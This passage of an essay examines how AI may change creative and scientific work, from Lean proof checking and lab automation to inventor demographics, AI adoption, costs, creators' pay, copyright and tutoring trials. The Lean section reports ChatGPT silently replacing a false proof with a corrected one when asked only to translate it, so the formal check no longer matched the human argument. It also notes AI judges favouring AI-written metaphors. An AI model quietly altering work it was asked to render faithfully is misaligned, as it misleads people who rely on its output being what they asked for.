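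*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that the profession give up its "ownership culture", in which careers depend on being first, and base hiring more on talks, discussions and oral examinations. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) encourages mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. Both proposals leave people with a creative role even if machines prove all the theorems, since someone still has to decide which mathematics deserves attention.

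### AI as tester, filter and teacher

AI itself could clear some of the backlog by testing, sorting and explaining new work. Testing has gone furthest in mathematics, where AI systems now translate arguments into Lean so a computer can check them. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that also tries to make sure the translation keeps the original meaning.

That second check matters because Lean can confirm a theorem without confirming the explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², which give −1 instead of 1 when *x* is zero, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT produced a correct proof that used the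 right factors. Lean accepted that proof, although the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. For example, one step in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching step in Lean needs five. Lean still confirms the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a student who learns from the paper is studying an argument that Lean has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every possible mathematical text faithfully. That result covers the hardest cases, so AI may still translate most ordinary papers well.

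A checked proof may also be of little use to anyone else. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, mentions a distinction between code that a proof checker accepts and code that people can read, maintain and reuse.

AI has worked well as a filter in laboratory science when researchers could test its choices. For *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a model on 2,335 molecules and used it to rank about 6,000 others by how likely they were to stop bacteria growing. Of the 99 top-ranked molecules they tested, 51 worked. Of 63 from the bottom of the ranking, only two did. In Weitzman's terms, the model made each test much more likely to succeed, though no faster. It shortened only the search for candidates, and a molecule that works in a dish is still far from being a medicine.

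Automated testing can also add errors. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. The errors arose partly because the software had misread the X-ray patterns that identify a material, and human chemists took months to correct them.

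AI has also helped authors check papers before reviewers see them. The STOC 2026 conference offered an optional AI review to people submitting papers. Google Research's *Gemini provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists at STOC 2026* (2025) reports that authors chose the review for more than 80 per cent of submitted papers, and that 97 per cent of survey respondents found the feedback helpful. The survey result reflects volunteers' opinions and was reported by the company that made the tool, so it does not show how many errors the tool caught or missed.

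Filtering works less well for stories and songs, where no proof checker or test on bacteria can correct the AI's judgement. AI judges have favoured AI-written metaphors over human ones. A filter trained on past successes may also reject the unusual work that a culture most needs to find. If millions of people rely on the same filter, they will all miss the same work.

There is even less evidence that AI can explain its discoveries. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and new ideas only briefly. He expects this to improve, but warns that an explanation can be too smooth, because readers learn where the difficulty lies when a human author labours over a paragraph. AI tutors have helped students with ordinary topics, but nobody has yet shown that one can get a specialist to understand the Riemann proof.

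Even excellent explanations take time to absorb. Suppose a mathematician needs a week to understand a paper, so she can read 50 of the 500 that her field produces each year. An AI tutor then cuts the time to a day, so she can read 250 a year, but by then the field produces 5,000. She learns five times as much as before, but the share of her field that she can follow falls from 10% to 5%.

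## Who would get the tools and the gains

A field that produces more than its members can read benefits from having more members, and supporters of the Renaissance case expect AI to bring them in by removing practical obstacles. For invention, though, the best evidence suggests that many talented people never reach those obstacles because they never consider inventing.

### Why so many talented children never invent

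In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017; journal version 2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked tax returns to American patent records from 1996 to 2014, covering 1.2 million patent applicants and recipients. Children of the richest 1 per cent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. White children were more than three times as likely as black children, and 82 per cent of 40-year-old inventors were men. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, America would have four times as many inventors.

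Differences in early ability explain only part of this. Bell and his co-authors used school records for 2.5 million children in New York City and found that third-grade maths scores, at about age eight, accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention between rich and poor. Poor children at the top of their class were still much less likely to invent than rich children with the same scores. By eighth grade, scores accounted for half of the gap, which suggests poorer children fall behind as they grow up.

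Childhood exposure to invention seems to matter a great deal. Adults now living in Boston are unusually likely to hold computing patents if they grew up in Silicon Valley, and medical-device patents if they grew up in Minneapolis, where many firms make such devices. Children of people with amplifier patents are far more likely to patent amplifiers themselves than antennas. Neither genes nor good schools could easily explain such a narrow match. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women near them did, but the number of male inventors nearby made no difference to them. Bell and colleagues estimate that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to a more inventive one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17 to 50 per cent.

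Bell and his co-authors found less evidence that a lack of money holds adults back. At the colleges that produce the most inventors, such as MIT, students from poor and rich families patent at similar rates. Inventors from disadvantaged groups also produce inventions about as good as everyone else's. If high barriers let through only the most gifted people from these groups, their inventions should be better than average. The researchers conclude that America has many "lost Einsteins", who would have made important inventions if they had grown up around inventors.

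Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 talented children grow up around inventors, and that half of those 200 later find the money and skills to invent something, producing 100 inventors. If AI removed every practical obstacle, there would be 200 inventors, but the other 800 children would still never try. Introducing twice as many children to inventors would also produce 200, without AI, and doing both would produce 400. Cheap tools therefore help more in places where children already see people inventing. They could widen the absolute gap between rich and poor, because doubling a large number of inventors adds more than doubling a small number.

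In Bell and colleagues' data, girls who lived among male inventors were no more likely to invent, though they could presumably learn about technologies such as amplifiers from them. Bell and colleagues think role models or networks explain this pattern better than general schooling does. AI might introduce children to invention, for example by telling a girl with no engineers in her family what engineers do, but a chatbot is a poor substitute for role models or networks. A classmate who builds games with AI might be a good role model.

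Patents are also a narrow measure of creativity. Nearly every child hears songs and knows someone who sings, so lack of exposure is probably a smaller obstacle to songwriting than to inventing amplifiers. The Renaissance case is stronger for songs and short films than for inventions, since many people have already imagined making a song or a short film.

### Who uses AI, and how much of that use is creative

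Most people of working age do not yet use generative AI. Microsoft estimates usage from activity on its own products and adjusts for differences between countries in devices and internet access. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 18.8 per cent for the second quarter. The figure was 33 per cent in the United States, 64.3 per cent in Singapore and, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), 13.4 per cent in Thailand.

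| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries ("Global North") | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Poorer countries ("Global South") | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Richer countries' rate divided by poorer countries' | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but not in relative terms. Usage grew by about 5 per cent in both groups, so people in richer countries remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. The figures are least reliable where access is probably lowest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft lacks enough data for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa and assigns them their region's average.

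Web traffic suggests faster growth in a different group of countries. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026) counted visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from the member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the average share of the population using these chatbots rose from about 18 to 28 per cent. In Singapore it rose from 36 to 63 per cent, which is close to Microsoft's figure even though the two methods are very different.

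Within the United States, usage varies with age and education. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 61 per cent of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In 2023 the figures were 33 and 4 per cent. A 2025 Brookings Institution analysis, which Digital Applied (2026) cites, found that 57 per cent of Americans had used generative AI for personal purposes. The rate was 67 per cent among those with a bachelor's degree, which implies about half among everyone else. Usage therefore differs less by education than by age, although having tried a tool once is weak evidence of being able to use it well.

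Only a small part of this use is creative. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that in Pew's survey 42 per cent used chatbots to search for information, 38 per cent for tasks at work and 24 per cent to create or edit images. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere studied about 1.1 million conversations. Creating images made up 4.2 per cent of messages, looking for creative ideas 3.9 per cent and writing fiction 1.4 per cent, a little under a tenth in total. The share depends on what counts as creative, because someone who asks for help with code may be designing a game. Nearly a tenth of the messages on a service with hundreds of millions of users is still a great deal of creative activity.

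Users report large gains. In a Microsoft survey of people who use AI at work, 58 per cent said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). Microsoft sells AI to employers, and respondents may have counted work that isn't especially creative, such as a spreadsheet that AI built for them. Still, the result suggests that many people are using AI to attempt new things as well as to finish old ones faster.

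### How fast the tools are getting cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on each of five tests of AI ability, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If a job that costs $10 today follows the average trend, it will cost 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year. After two years, it falls less than fivefold a year.

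Buyers may notice a much smaller fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 21,000 advertised prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year:

e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48

In other words, they roughly halved each year. A user who switches every few months to the cheapest model that is good enough can get a decline close to Roodman and Bye's, but most of the market moves more slowly. Zhu also found that the cost of each completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out much more reasoning before they answer. Leaving out tests whose questions might have leaked into the models' training moved Zhu's estimate of the yearly change by 0.49 log points.

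The most capable systems are getting more expensive to run, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the increase at 3- to 18-fold a year. Someone who only needs what was possible last year, such as a teenager making cartoons for her friends, will pay much less. But someone who always wants the best, such as a film-maker whose rivals all use the newest model, may pay more.

Price is only one obstacle. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft blames the divide between countries on unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity. Several chatbots already have free versions, and another 13-fold price cut would do little for people without reliable electricity.

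### Who controls the tools

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much a single company can restrict access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models. The largest open models are far too big for a home computer, but many companies can host them and compete on price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI says such models are accessible to billions of people, which overstates access because the analysis assumed a top gaming card that costs about $2,000.

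Closed models are close to one another as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. The difference *d* between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer the higher-rated model:

share preferring it = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was 22 points ahead of OpenAI's, which means people would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. It was 79 points ahead of the best model from China's DeepSeek, and people would prefer it to that model 61 per cent of the time. A user who loses one chatbot can therefore replace it with another that is nearly as good for everyday requests. This makes Koopman's comparison with Renaissance patronage less worrying, because users, like painters with several possible patrons, have more freedom than they would if they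 depended on one.

Revenue is much more concentrated. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annual revenue at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, while six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much as those two combined. Computing power is expensive enough to keep most newcomers out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

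Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes both cases. An interruption of less than three weeks does little harm to most creative work, but a long one would leave the public dependent on open models and put the companies' own staff, who could still use unreleased models, further ahead of everyone else.

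Large teams of agents are the hardest part of the technology to share out. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once with the best models, or almost 2 billion with cheap ones. For about 8 billion people, that is one top agent for every 50 to 270 people, or one cheap agent for every four. Few people need an agent around the clock, so the supply would go further than those ratios suggest. But a drug company that runs 100,000 top agents day and night can outbid many novelists for access. Cheap tools could give almost everyone a capable assistant while leaving ambitious research to organisations that can pay for thousands of agents.

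### What has happened to creators' pay

Studies of freelancers give the clearest evidence, because job websites record every contract. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the large freelancing site Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected writing jobs won about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month than those in less affected fields, and their earnings fell by about 5 per cent. After the release of image generators, designers and illustrators lost about 9 per cent of their earnings. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best of them may have lost more.

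In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a larger effect on how many jobs clients advertised. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work that AI could easily do, such as writing and coding, had fallen by 21 per cent relative to those for more manual work. Clients posted 17 per cent fewer image-making jobs after image generators arrived.

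Those figures describe the tools of 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI reports that American adults could identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure was 54 per cent, which is close to guessing. AI agents' scores on paid freelance projects have also risen steeply. An illustrator today probably faces more competition from AI than the early studies found, though some illustrators may have moved into work that AI does badly.

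Surveys support the same conclusion but are less reliable, because people who have lost work have more reason to answer. In January 2024, Britain's Society of Authors found that 26 per cent of the illustrators and 36 per cent of the translators who answered its survey had already lost work to generative AI.

Software shows that cheaper production doesn't always mean less work for people. Microsoft counted about 2.2 million software developers in the United States in 2025, a record and 8.5 per cent more than in 2024, even though AI was writing more and more of the code. In March 2026 the number was about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier. As software gets cheaper, companies seem to want so much more of it that they need more developers. Demand for logos may not grow as much, because a café needs only one logo even if it costs almost nothing.

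A larger audience also has to support more creators. If total book sales rose by only 7 per cent, like Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of the value to readers, while the number of new books tripled, the average new book would earn about 36 per cent of what it used to:

1.07 / 3 ≈ 0.36

Readers and people who only wanted to publish a book gain from this. Authors who live on their royalties could lose income, even if AI improves their own books. The large amount of AI music puts similar pressure on musicians' incomes where fraudulent streams divert royalties from a shared pool.

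### Copyright and who gets paid

Most generative AI models were trained on people's work, and American courts have only partly decided whether the companies must pay for it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with AI companies on training. One of them, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had lawfully bought but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

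The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books before legal fees, and authors often share it with their publishers. To qualify, a book had to be registered on time with the US Copyright Office, which excluded many foreign and self-published authors. The money compensates authors for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one $20 copy of a novel, from which the author might earn $2, can train on it without further payment.

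The other judge, Vince Chhabria, was more sympathetic to authors. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its AI hurt their sales. But he thought copying books to train AI would often be illegal, since the resulting models can flood the market with competing books. Data on new releases and sales could help authors make that argument in later cases.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal cases to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle what novelists and illustrators are owed. Lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

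Copyright also affects people who create with AI. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to count as the author of the output. People can own the parts they write themselves and the way they select and arrange the rest. A student who films some scenes, generates others and edits them together would have rights in her film. Someone who typed one line to get a song could not use American copyright to stop a stranger from selling it. The new creators in the Renaissance case will therefore find it hard to earn money from their work unless they do much of it themselves.

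### Why the same tutor can help or harm

AI could benefit people who lack skill by teaching them, and three randomised trials in 2026 tested this. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, and Google DeepMind equates it to more than a year of typical progress.

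In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning website Khan Academy. Students with access to its AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of students who used the site without it, mainly because they rarely used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues report that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a trial across 30 instructors at an American university. That drop is enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

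The teachers in Sierra Leone probably contributed to the difference, but the trials also involved different countries, ages, subjects and measures of success, so comparing them cannot prove it. An earlier experiment, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that offered hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but those students later scored 17 per cent lower than students without AI on an exam taken without it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did almost no harm on the exam. Both versions ran on the same model, so the design of the tutor must have made the difference.

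The students in Sierra Leone who were already strong gained most, but in Doshi and Hauser's story-writing experiment the less creative writers did. AI may help weaker people most when it does part of the work for them, and stronger people most when they have to learn from it. If so, giving every child the same AI tutor could raise the general level of skill but leave the weakest students further behind, unless their teachers used the time it saved to help them.
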